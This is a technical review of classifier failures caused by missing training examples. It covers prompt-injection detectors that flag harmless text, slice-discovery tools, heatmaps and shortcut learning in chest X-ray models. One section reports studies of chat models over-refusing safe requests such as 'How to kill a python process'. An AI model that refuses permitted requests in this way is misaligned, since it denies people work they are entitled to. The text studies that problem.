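Prompt injection is text meant to give a language model unauthorised instructions, for instance from inside a document the model is reading. Developers often put a small classifier in front of the model to block such text. Words such as "ignore" are common in both injections and harmless requests. Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that a leading detector, ProtectAIv2, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

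To measure how often this happens, the researchers built NotInject, a test set of harmless sentences. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of ordinary requests, then picked as trigger words those that ranked much higher among the injections. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 sentences, divided equally among those with one, two and three trigger words, and the researchers checked them by hand. Since all the sentences are harmless, a detector's false-positive rate is the percentage it flags.

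| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

The first three detectors also flagged most of the other harmless text, so trigger words can't account for all of their false positives. ProtectAIv2 gives clearer evidence of the effect of trigger words, because it flagged about three times as many harmless sentences with trigger words as other harmless texts. A low false-positive rate doesn't prove that a detector is good, since LlamaGuard3, a general safety model, flagged almost nothing in NotInject but also missed most injections.

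The developers of the existing detectors had not released their training data, so Li and Liu could not check it for missing harmless examples. They trained their own detector, InjecGuard, on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. To find words that it wrongly treated as signs of an attack, they ran it on each entry in its vocabulary and noted which ones it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of the flagged entries, and retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences added to its training data.

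They also tried adding 435 injections in formats that the original data under-represented, such as tables and emails.

| Training data | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Plus 435 injections | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Basic data plus 1,000 harmless sentences | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
| Plus both | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

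Adding only injections to the training data made the detector better at catching injections but worse on harmless sentences with trigger words. Retraining it from scratch with harmless sentences added, at little more than 1% of the data, cut those false positives by more than half without reducing the number of injections caught. Training the detector with the extra injections first and then fine-tuning it on the harmless sentences worked much less well, and the detector still flagged 31.9% of NotInject.

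These results probably overstate the repair, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added training sentences and the test sentences from similar instructions. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested whether such a repair carries over to other harmless text. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data almost eliminated false positives on test prompts built in a similar way. False positives remained common on security-related prompts from public collections, even after more look-alikes were added. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on an ordinary test still flagged about a third of these public prompts. The researchers chose them to be difficult, so the rate in everyday use would be lower. They did not test whether adding examples from the public collections to the training data would have closed the gap.

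The same detector, now called PIGuard, also flags many harmless tool outputs, which are the text a program returns when a language model uses it, such as a confirmation that a password has changed. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. These false positives would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of the same outputs, but only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. Two other detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the AgentDojo outputs, so false positives on this kind of text are avoidable. The comparison does not establish whether those two detectors were trained on tool outputs.

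Newer safety models do much better on NotInject, though trigger words still affect some of them. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the sentences.

### Chat models that refuse safe requests

A chat model in effect classifies requests too, since it either answers or refuses. Many models refuse some safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal with safe requests like this.

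The same paper describes over-refusal as a side effect of safety alignment, the additional training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. With stronger safety training, a model refuses more harmful requests, but it may also refuse more harmless look-alikes. A shortage of harmless look-alikes in the training data would explain this, just as it explains the toxicity filter's mistakes. But stronger training might make a model more cautious about every doubtful request, even if its data included plenty of harmless look-alikes.

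The evidence that missing examples cause over-refusal in chat models is therefore weaker than the evidence for the filters, where researchers added harmless texts, retrained the classifier and measured the change. A comparable test would keep a chat model's harmful training examples fixed and vary only the number of harmless examples that resemble them. Other researchers look for a cause of over-refusal in how the trained model processes a request.

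Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, attribute over-refusal to internal representations that do not effectively separate harmless look-alikes from malicious requests. This is compatible with a gap in the training data, because a model trained on few harmless look-alikes would have had few examples from which to learn the distinction.

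*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) locates the problem at a later stage, when the model chooses its next word. When the model over-refused, its candidates still included words that could begin a proper answer, but it chose a refusal. A method that adjusts this choice without retraining reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average across five test sets, while refusals of malicious requests rose by 0.13%. At least some over-refusal can therefore be corrected without new training examples, although a training gap may still have caused it.

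Other corrections make a model less cautious in general. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three ways of reducing the influence of words that trigger refusals in four Llama models. All three made the models answer more safe requests, but also more unsafe ones. The trade-off was milder in Llama 3.1 8B than in older models, so it seems to depend on how developers build and train the model. The comparison does not show which change was responsible.

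## Planted gaps and the tools that look for them

People who use a chat model or a commercial filter usually can't see its training data, so when it fails they can only suspect that some kind of example was missing. Researchers can avoid this doubt by planting a gap. They take a dataset whose contents they know, remove most or all examples of one kind, and train a classifier on the rest. They can then measure how badly the classifier does on the kind they removed, and check whether an automatic search tool finds that subgroup.

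### Failure without a shortcut

A classifier can fail on a missing subgroup because the subgroup looks different from everything in training, even if no background or word misleads it. For example, a classifier that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers may not recognise a Dalmatian.

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, built four tests of this kind from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They grouped similar classes into broader superclasses, so the original classes became named subgroups. For each superclass, they used a random half of the subgroups for training and the other half for testing.

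| Test | Superclasses | Subgroups of each in training | Subgroups of each in the test | Example from training | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 | 10 | Produce: broccoli, orange and eight others | Mushroom, banana and eight others |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 | 4 | Footwear: clog, running shoe and two others | Sandal, cowboy boot and two others |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 | 2 | Dogs: bloodhound, Pekinese | Great Pyrenees, papillon |
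| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 | 2 | Boats: gondola, trimaran | Catamaran, canoe |

ImageNet's classes already belong to a hierarchy based on word meanings, which groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". A classifier trained on umbrellas could not be expected to recognise a roof, so the researchers reorganised the hierarchy by appearance.

As a check that the tests were reasonable, crowd workers saw 20 training photographs from each of two unnamed superclasses, then sorted new photographs between the two. They did only slightly worse on unseen subgroups than on familiar ones, and in Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error.

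The accuracy of networks given standard training fell by more than 30% in most cases. When the best network had to choose between only two superclasses, as the workers did, it beat them on familiar subgroups but did worse on unseen ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because people who see photographs of bloodhounds and Pekinese will recognise them as dogs, even without the name, and already know what other dogs look like. The workers' results show that the photographs contain enough information to do the task, but not that people would learn more than a network from the same examples.

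The networks were designed in 2020 or earlier. Those that were more accurate on familiar subgroups also kept a larger fraction of that accuracy on unseen ones, so better networks designed since then may have narrowed the gap.

Retraining only a network's last layer on the unseen subgroups raised its accuracy on them considerably. The earlier layers must therefore already have extracted much of the information needed to classify them, but the last layer had not learned to use it. Accuracy was still lower than that of a network trained entirely on those subgroups, so the earlier layers had also failed to extract some of the necessary information.

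### How this differs from a shortcut

Removing a misleading cue can largely fix a shortcut, as cutting away the backgrounds did in Waterbirds, but BREEDS has no obvious cue to remove. Santurkar and colleagues tried training networks on pictures with altered textures, which encourages them to use shape instead. These networks did consistently worse than the others, even after the researchers retrained the last layer on the unseen subgroups, which suggests that texture was useful evidence rather than a shortcut.

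Fixing a shortcut also takes different examples from fixing a missing subgroup. A shortcut needs counterexamples, such as the dogs on beds in the MetaShift experiment. If Dalmatians are missing from the training data, photographs of poodles in more places would do little to help a classifier recognise them.

The two kinds of failure can overlap, though. If the training data contains leopards but no Dalmatians, spots become a sign of "cat" because the Dalmatians that would have been counterexamples are missing. Removing subgroups at random probably creates some accidental cues like this.

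In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues planted both kinds of failure. To create a shortage of examples, they used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 20 superclasses, each made up of five equally common subclasses. In every superclass, they removed 75% of one subclass, such as beavers in "aquatic mammals" or sharks in "fish", from the training set. Given how they split each subclass's 500 original training photographs, this left about 50 beavers among 850 aquatic mammals, or 6% instead of 20%. The network's overall accuracy was 69.6%.

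The reduced subclass was always the one on which a network trained on the full data had done worst. Beavers were therefore already hard to classify before the removal, so the shortage can't explain all the errors on them.

To plant a shortcut, they made gender correlate with age in the celebrity portraits, then trained a network on them to tell old faces from young ones.

| Subgroup | Training examples | Accuracy |
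|---|---|---|
| Old men | 24,812 | 90.4% |
| Young women | 24,812 | 91.5% |
| Old women | 6,203 | 54.2% |
| Young men | 6,203 | 56.8% |

The network failed on the rare subgroups even though each had more than 6,000 examples. It labelled many old women young and many young men old, the errors a rule based on gender would make. A shortage of beaver pictures wouldn't necessarily cause paired errors like these, because it removes examples of one animal without making another attribute misleading.

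### How Domino searches for a failing subgroup

The researchers in these experiments knew which subgroup to test, but a developer usually doesn't, and photographs rarely come with labels for every attribute that might matter. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites classifiers for collapsed lungs that rely on chest drains, a treatment device that hospital records may not mention. Slice discovery is the automatic search for such subgroups, which are called slices.

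Domino, a tool for this search, needs labelled examples and the classifier's predictions on them, but not access to the classifier's internals. Suppose most training photographs of birds show sky, so the classifier reports birds in empty skies. Domino looks for this failure in three steps.

It first turns every photograph into an embedding. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and puts both in the same embedding space. The embedding of a photograph of an empty sky is therefore close to that of the phrase "a photo of sky".

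Domino then sorts the photographs into clusters according to both their content and the classifier's mistakes. With $z_i$ for the embedding of photograph $i$, $y_i$ for its correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ for the classifier's prediction, it looks for the clusters $S_j$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

The factor with $z_i$ favours clusters of similar pictures, and the other two favour clusters whose members have the same label and the same prediction. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the labels and predictions, but may group pictures that have little in common. The researchers set it to 10. Domino makes 25 clusters and keeps those in which the predictions differ most from the labels. In a cluster of empty skies, for example, the label would always be "no bird" and the prediction usually "bird".

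To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. It then returns the phrase that best matches the result, which represents how the cluster differs from the rest of that class. For ImageNet, the researchers made the candidate phrases by putting "a photo of" before each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia.

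### The 1,235 planted failures

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino and earlier tools on 1,235 classifiers with planted failures. They included a classifier only if its accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on the planted subgroup than on everything else, so each case contained a real failure to find. The data came from celebrity portraits, ImageNet, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity.

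The table groups the failures by cause. Its last two columns cover ordinary photographs and show how often Domino ranked the subgroup's correct name, or a synonym, first or in the top ten.

| Cause | Strength | Number of classifiers | Correct name first | Correct name in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 1% to 10% of its class | 202 | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Attribute correlated with the label | Correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 | 41.0% | 55.4% |
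| Wrong labels in one subgroup | 1% to 30% of its labels | 327 | 39.0% | 48.7% |

If both labels and both attribute values are equally common, a correlation of $\alpha$ means that the attribute matches the label in a fraction $(1+\alpha)/2$ of the examples. The planted correlations therefore give matches in 60% to 90% of examples. The 95% match in the cows and camels example would be a correlation of 0.9, so even the strongest planted cue had a larger share of counterexamples.

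Domino found the planted subgroup in 36% of the 1,235 cases, and no earlier tool found it in more than 23%. The researchers scored each tool by counting how many of the ten highest-ranked examples in each cluster belonged to the planted subgroup. By this measure, rare subgroups were generally harder to find than the other two kinds. Since they make up only 16% of the cases, the overall 36% probably overstates how often Domino found them.

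It may be too pessimistic in another respect. A trained classifier can have failures that nobody planted, and a tool that finds one of these instead gets no credit. To avoid this problem, the researchers also simulated classifiers whose predictions were unusually bad on the planted subgroup and wrong at random elsewhere. On ordinary photographs, the simulated predictions were right 40% of the time inside the subgroup and 75% of the time outside it. The tools often did better on the simulated classifiers than on the trained ones. But simulated failures can be more severe than real ones, which may explain part of the improvement.

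For correlated attributes, Domino often did worse than a much simpler method that groups examples by their correct label and the classifier's prediction, without using the images. When a bird classifier relies on the sky, its false positives are mostly pictures of empty sky, and the birds it misses are mostly those photographed against other backgrounds. Separating the two kinds of error therefore nearly isolates both subgroups, although someone still has to look at the images to see what each group has in common.

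This method is less useful for rare subgroups, because their errors are mixed with many others of the same type. In ordinary photographs, Domino's clustering step found rare subgroups and subgroups with wrong labels with about twice the average precision of the next-best method, George, which clusters each class separately.

### Why rare subgroups are hard to find

Suppose a class has 1,000 examples in the searched data, and the classifier gets half of one subgroup wrong but only a tenth of the rest. The subgroup's share of the errors then depends heavily on how common the subgroup is.

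| Subgroup's share of the class | Errors in the subgroup | Other errors | Subgroup's share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 5% | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The classifier fails equally badly on the subgroup in each of the first four rows. Someone who looked through the errors would probably notice the subgroup at 20%, but at 1% a tool has to pick out five related errors from 104, and five pictures may resemble each other by chance.

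The results also depend on where the embeddings come from. Earlier tools often took them from the classifier itself, but with trained classifiers and ordinary photographs, using CLIP embeddings instead raised precision by nearly 15 percentage points. The difference was much smaller for correlated attributes. A classifier that relies on the sky has to represent it, so a tool can find the sky in the classifier's own embeddings, but a classifier that never learned to recognise a rare kind of animal may not represent that animal separately from the others.

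Jain and colleagues found a related problem with the age classifier. It had fitted its training set perfectly, so a search that used its own embeddings predicted that it would classify every training picture correctly, including those of old women. A search that relies on a network's own training data and embeddings therefore misses the failure when the network has memorised its counterexamples. Jain and colleagues instead used CLIP and learned the pattern of mistakes from pictures held out of training.

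### Why 80% and 36% are not comparable

Jain and colleagues designed their own search tool. For each class, it trains a linear classifier to predict from a picture's CLIP embedding whether the original network will get the picture right. The weights of this second classifier define a direction that runs from easy pictures to hard ones. To describe the hard ones, the tool compares each candidate caption, such as "a photo of a beaver", with a general caption for the class. Let $c$ and $r$ be the embeddings of the two captions. The tool takes

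$$d = \frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

and chooses the caption whose $d$ points furthest in the hard direction. Like Domino's subtraction, this removes what the caption merely says about the class as a whole.

On CIFAR-100, the tool ranked the reduced subclass first for 16 of the 20 superclasses (80%) and in the top two for 19 (95%). These results aren't directly comparable with Domino's 36%, which is based on the pictures Domino selected rather than on how it described them. Domino's descriptions of rare subgroups give a closer comparison, though still not a fair one.

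| | Jain and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Domino, rare subgroups in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup's share of its class in the data searched | About 20% | 1% to 10% |
| Candidate descriptions | 5 | About 10,000 |
| Chance of ranking the right one first by luck | 20% | About 0.01% |
| Right description ranked first | 80% | 34.7% |

The five captions were the names of the five subclasses, so the tool only had to pick out the hardest one. Jain and colleagues had also removed beavers from the training set but not from the validation set, where the tool learned the pattern of mistakes. Beavers were still a fifth of the aquatic mammals there, which gave the tool far more of their errors to learn from than a validation set with the same gap would have. Eyuboglu and colleagues, by contrast, drew the training and validation data from the same skewed source, as a developer who splits a collection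 at random would. Choosing subclasses that were already hard probably made the CIFAR-100 search easier too.

Jain and colleagues compared the two tools directly on the age classifier. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test pictures but 89% of the pictures their tool predicted the network would get wrong, and it selected these subgroups more reliably than Domino did. Their tool's descriptions were also more useful. For the old faces, its first choices were phrases about young women, which correctly identified gender as the problem, while Domino's included "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of tina turner". Domino looks for the phrase closest to the average of a cluster, so it can choose the name of a person who happens to resemble that average.

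However, the age classifier suits Jain and colleagues' tool because each class has one dominant failure. The tool learns only one direction per class, so it can't separate several failures in the same class, whereas Domino can return several clusters. Jain and colleagues also balanced the validation set for this comparison. When they gave it the same skew as the training set, with 810 examples of each rare subgroup and 3,240 of each common one, the tool still identified gender, although it had fewer relevant mistakes to learn from.

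They also ran their tool where no failure had been planted, including on a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Among X-rays of patients without fluid, 38% were taken from front to back, which hospitals do when patients are too ill to stand. These made up 55% of the classifier's mistakes in that group and 60% of the images the tool flagged as likely errors. The researchers could check this because the dataset records the direction of each X-ray, but most attributes have no such record to check a tool's suggestion against.

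### Heatmaps

Another way to look for a shortcut is to ask which parts of a picture influenced the classifier. A heatmap colours each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes one method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons in the layer before, in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel $x_i$ has a share $R(x_i)$, and the shares add up to the original output:

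$$f(x) = \sum_i R(x_i).$$

As a demonstration, the researchers added a watermark to portraits, usually making it bolder on smiling faces, and trained a network to recognise smiles in them. The heatmaps showed that the network was using the watermark, and that in some pictures it made almost no use of the mouth.

A watermark in a corner is easy to detect because it is visible and separate from the face. If the shortcut is a colour cast or a texture that covers the whole picture, the useful and the misleading evidence come from the same pixels. A heatmap would highlight a red digit whether the network was using its colour or its shape.

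Someone who does not suspect a cue may also look at the wrong heatmaps. A network that relies on watermarks can still produce sensible heatmaps for pictures without them, so a few good examples are weak evidence that the network is sound. Eyuboglu and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, describe the usual combination of heatmaps and manual inspection as slow and prone to confirmation bias. Explanations made people trust the husky classifier less, but snow is an easy cue to recognise.

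Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, is meant to make the search more systematic. It computes heatmaps for many pictures, measures how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and sorts them into clusters. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to a different way the classifier reaches its decisions. In one example, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clusters, one in which the network used colour and one in which it used shape. SpRAy can also compare the network's activity in deeper layers, where colour and shape may be separate even though they occupy the same pixels.

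A person still has to look at the clusters and decide which ones represent shortcuts. The 2026 study also tested SpRAy in difficult but realistic conditions, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation set. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex. It also struggled when the subgroups were severely unbalanced, which is when a developer most needs to find the rare subgroup.

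Heatmaps are probably less useful for failures that don't come from a shortcut. A network that misclassifies a beaver may be using only the pixels that show the beaver, and a heatmap would then show nothing suspicious.

### When the search data has the same gap

All these tools need data to search, and a validation set split off from the training data usually has the same gaps. Eyuboglu and colleagues count a search as successful if the examples selected by some rule $\psi$ mostly belong to the planted subgroup $S$, or formally if

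$$P(S = 1 \mid \psi = 1) > \beta$$

for a chosen threshold $\beta$. If no example in the data belongs to the subgroup, the probability on the left is zero whichever examples the tool selects. This limit comes from the data, so a better clustering method or embedding can't overcome it. The last row of the table of errors shows the same thing, since a subgroup with no examples has no errors to find.

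A heatmap can sometimes hint at a gap even when the network makes no mistakes on the available pictures. If the network classifies a cow correctly but the heatmap highlights the grass, a developer with no pictures of camels on grass can still guess that the network would fail on them. The developer then has to find or make such pictures to confirm the guess.

Some tools can generate the missing kinds of pictures. A counterfactual explainer changes a picture slightly until the classifier's answer changes. For the smile classifier, it sometimes altered the mouth, as it should, and sometimes only made the watermark bolder. The second kind of change produces a non-smiling face with a bold watermark, a combination that was rare in training, and the classifier labels it "smiling". According to the 2026 study, earlier work had used such pictures to reduce a network's reliance on a cue even when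 the training data had no counterexamples. A person or an unbiased model must judge whether each altered face is really smiling.

Small changes to existing pictures are much less likely to produce a breed of dog that is missing from the data. Santurkar and colleagues could measure how classifiers fail on missing breeds only because they had kept photographs of those breeds for the test. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a search tool can give developers a false sense of security, and advise using it alongside a representative test set with accurate labels.

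## Patients and faces missing from training sets

When a training set lacks a group of people, the classifier's mistakes can leave a patient untreated or make an innocent person a suspect. It can be hard to tell whether the missing data caused those mistakes. Researchers can remove women's X-rays from a public collection and retrain a classifier on the rest, but they usually can't retrain a company's face recognition system and can only test how it performs.

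### X-rays from one sex

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in 25-point steps. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 conditions such as pneumonia, hernia and pneumothorax (collapsed lung). They kept the amount of data the same and gave men and women equal numbers of cases of each disease, so that sex would not help predict the diagnosis. A fall in accuracy would therefore mean that the network was worse at reading X-rays from a sex rarely or never included in its training data, much as the networks in BREEDS did worse on unfamiliar breeds of dog.

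The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and measured the AUC, here the chance that a patient with the disease scores higher than one without it. Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the same was true in reverse. When only a quarter of the training images came from one sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than when half did. Raising that share from half to all brought no further significant gain. The researchers found the same tendency with two other network designs and with a second collection, CheXpert.

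The balanced training set had half as many women as the all-female one, but the men's X-rays seem to have made up for the missing women's quite well. A network apparently needs enough examples of each sex, beyond which the exact ratio of men to women matters little.

These results show how accuracy for one sex depends on the training set, but not why a given network is less accurate for one sex than the other. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, looked for the cause of such gaps in the same two collections. They used one X-ray per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred, and trained networks on sets that were 0%, 50% and 100% women. For most combinations of disease and collection, the networks did not always do better on the sex in the majority, so the training share alone does not explain the gap. With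 collapsed lungs, networks did better on men in the NIH collection even after training only on women, while in CheXpert they did better on women.

Anatomy, another possible cause, does not seem to explain the gap. Breast tissue can hide part of the lungs, and *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes how this makes X-rays of women harder to read even for radiologists. But the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Anatomy would also not explain why the gap reversed between collections.

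Weng and colleagues then trained networks to detect collapsed lungs on one collection and tested them on the other. The networks' performance differed greatly between men and women only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection they had been trained on. Something in the NIH images seemed to make collapsed lungs easier to detect in men, but the researchers could not identify it.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

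Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape. The drain is visible on an X-ray, so it is a good sign that the patient has, or recently had, a collapsed lung that somebody has already diagnosed.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined the errors of a network trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no drain. He then labelled the test images for drains, which let the researchers measure the network's performance separately on images with and without them.

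| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 |

The errors fall on the patients who most need a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. Most people who arrive at an emergency department with a collapsed lung don't yet have a drain, so 0.77 is a better guide to the network's performance there than the overall 0.87.

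Untreated collapsed lungs may also be smaller and harder to see, which could explain part of the difference. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports more direct evidence of a shortcut. Its networks gave higher scores to X-rays with drains even when the patient had no collapsed lung.

To find the cause of the gap between men and women, Olesen and colleagues used a slice discovery tool of the same general type as Domino. The share of patients with drains differed between the clusters it returned. According to existing drain labels, that share also differed by sex.

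| X-rays with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

This could explain why the gap reversed. In the NIH collection, the cue that the network relies on is more common in men with collapsed lungs than in women with them, so the network detects a larger share of the men's cases. In CheXpert, the cue is about equally common in men and women with collapsed lungs, but among patients without one it is more common in men, so more of these men get scores that are too high.

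A detector that looked only for drains would have an AUC of

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + P(\text{drain} \mid \text{collapsed}) - P(\text{drain} \mid \text{not collapsed})}{2}.$$

With the CheXpert figures, such a detector would score 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, although it ignores the lungs and the patient's sex. When Olesen and colleagues tested their networks on CheXpert images with the natural mix of drains, the difference between men and women was highly significant, but it was no longer significant on a test set with equal shares of drains for both sexes. That test could have missed a small gap, and the patients' other diseases also differed between the clusters, but the drains seem to explain most of the gap.

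The drain labels are uncertain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the collapsed lungs in their NIH test images. The share was below 50% in the labels that Olesen and colleagues used, some of which came from people without medical training.

Results from the same tool suggested that the network used a shortcut to detect atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. Among patients without the condition, cables from a heart monitor appeared in 95% of the sampled X-rays in the worst-classified cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with it, the cables appeared in 50% of those in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. The network apparently used the cables as a sign of disease, although the researchers did not test this by removing them.

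A developer who saw only the gap between men and women might have collected more X-rays of women. This could improve accuracy for women if the training data had very few of them, but the classifier would still rely on chest drains to identify collapsed lungs. To correct that, the developer needs X-rays of more untreated patients with collapsed lungs and more patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung.

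A classifier can use sex as a shortcut when the disease is much more common among men in the training data. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, a 2025 study of an imaging method that combines light and sound, tested this with classifiers trained on data in which artery disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or present only in men. In the last case, the data included no women with the disease, just as the earlier example included no camels on grass. Larrazabal and colleagues had ruled out this kind of shortcut by giving both sexes the same number of cases.

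More recent audits try to separate these causes. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can appear more accurate for one group of patients than another simply because the groups have different diseases. The paper therefore tests every demographic group on the same mix of diseases and labels. But this balancing doesn't help with factors missing from the records, such as an unrecorded chest drain. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticizes audits that divide patients only by recorded attributes such as sex for the same reason.

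### Rare fractures and bad labels

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found failures without an obvious shortcut. A network trained to detect hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of all fractures in the test set. It detected only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which break the neck of the thigh bone and made up 13% of the cases, and 90.0% of subtle fractures, which made up 6%. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the network detected 95.7% of another type that made up only 5% of the cases, although there were just 29 of those.

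Classifiers can also fail on common subgroups. In a collection of X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, degenerative joint disease accounted for 43% of the abnormal cases, but a network separated it from normal X-rays with an AUC of only 0.76. For metal implants, which accounted for 11%, the AUC was 0.98. Implants are easy to see, while signs of joint disease are subtle. Only 60% of the joint disease cases had originally been labeled abnormal, so adding more examples labeled the same way would have repeated the labeling errors.

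### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to radiology. Mount Sinai's labelling system also counted possible cases as pneumonia more readily.

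The researchers tested the networks on new patients from both hospitals and on outpatients from Indiana University's network, where 1.0% of the images showed pneumonia. For comparison, they calculated the AUC of a rule that ranked patients only by hospital.

| Trained on | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, both pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
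| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital only, no image | – | – | 0.861 | – |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the individual hospitals. Many comparisons in the pooled test paired a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a patient without pneumonia from the NIH, and recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia. With these figures, the formula for the drain detector gives about 0.86, close to the score of the rule that uses only the hospital.

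The network trained on the pooled hospitals had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so its drop from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 there does not by itself show that pooling made it worse. But a developer relying on the pooled score would have expected far too much of it.

To isolate the effect of the hospital cue, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

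| Pneumonia, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the first row, only about ten of the NIH patients have pneumonia, so NIH patients with pneumonia are almost a missing subgroup. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on new patients from the same hospitals, and the less that success carried over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain by about 0.09 either way because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The balanced network was the only one that did not do significantly worse in Indiana than on new patients from the same hospitals.

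A network that relies on which hospital a patient attends scores pneumonia patients too low at the hospital where the disease is rare, so it may miss them. At the other hospital, it scores healthy patients too high, so they may receive treatment they don't need.

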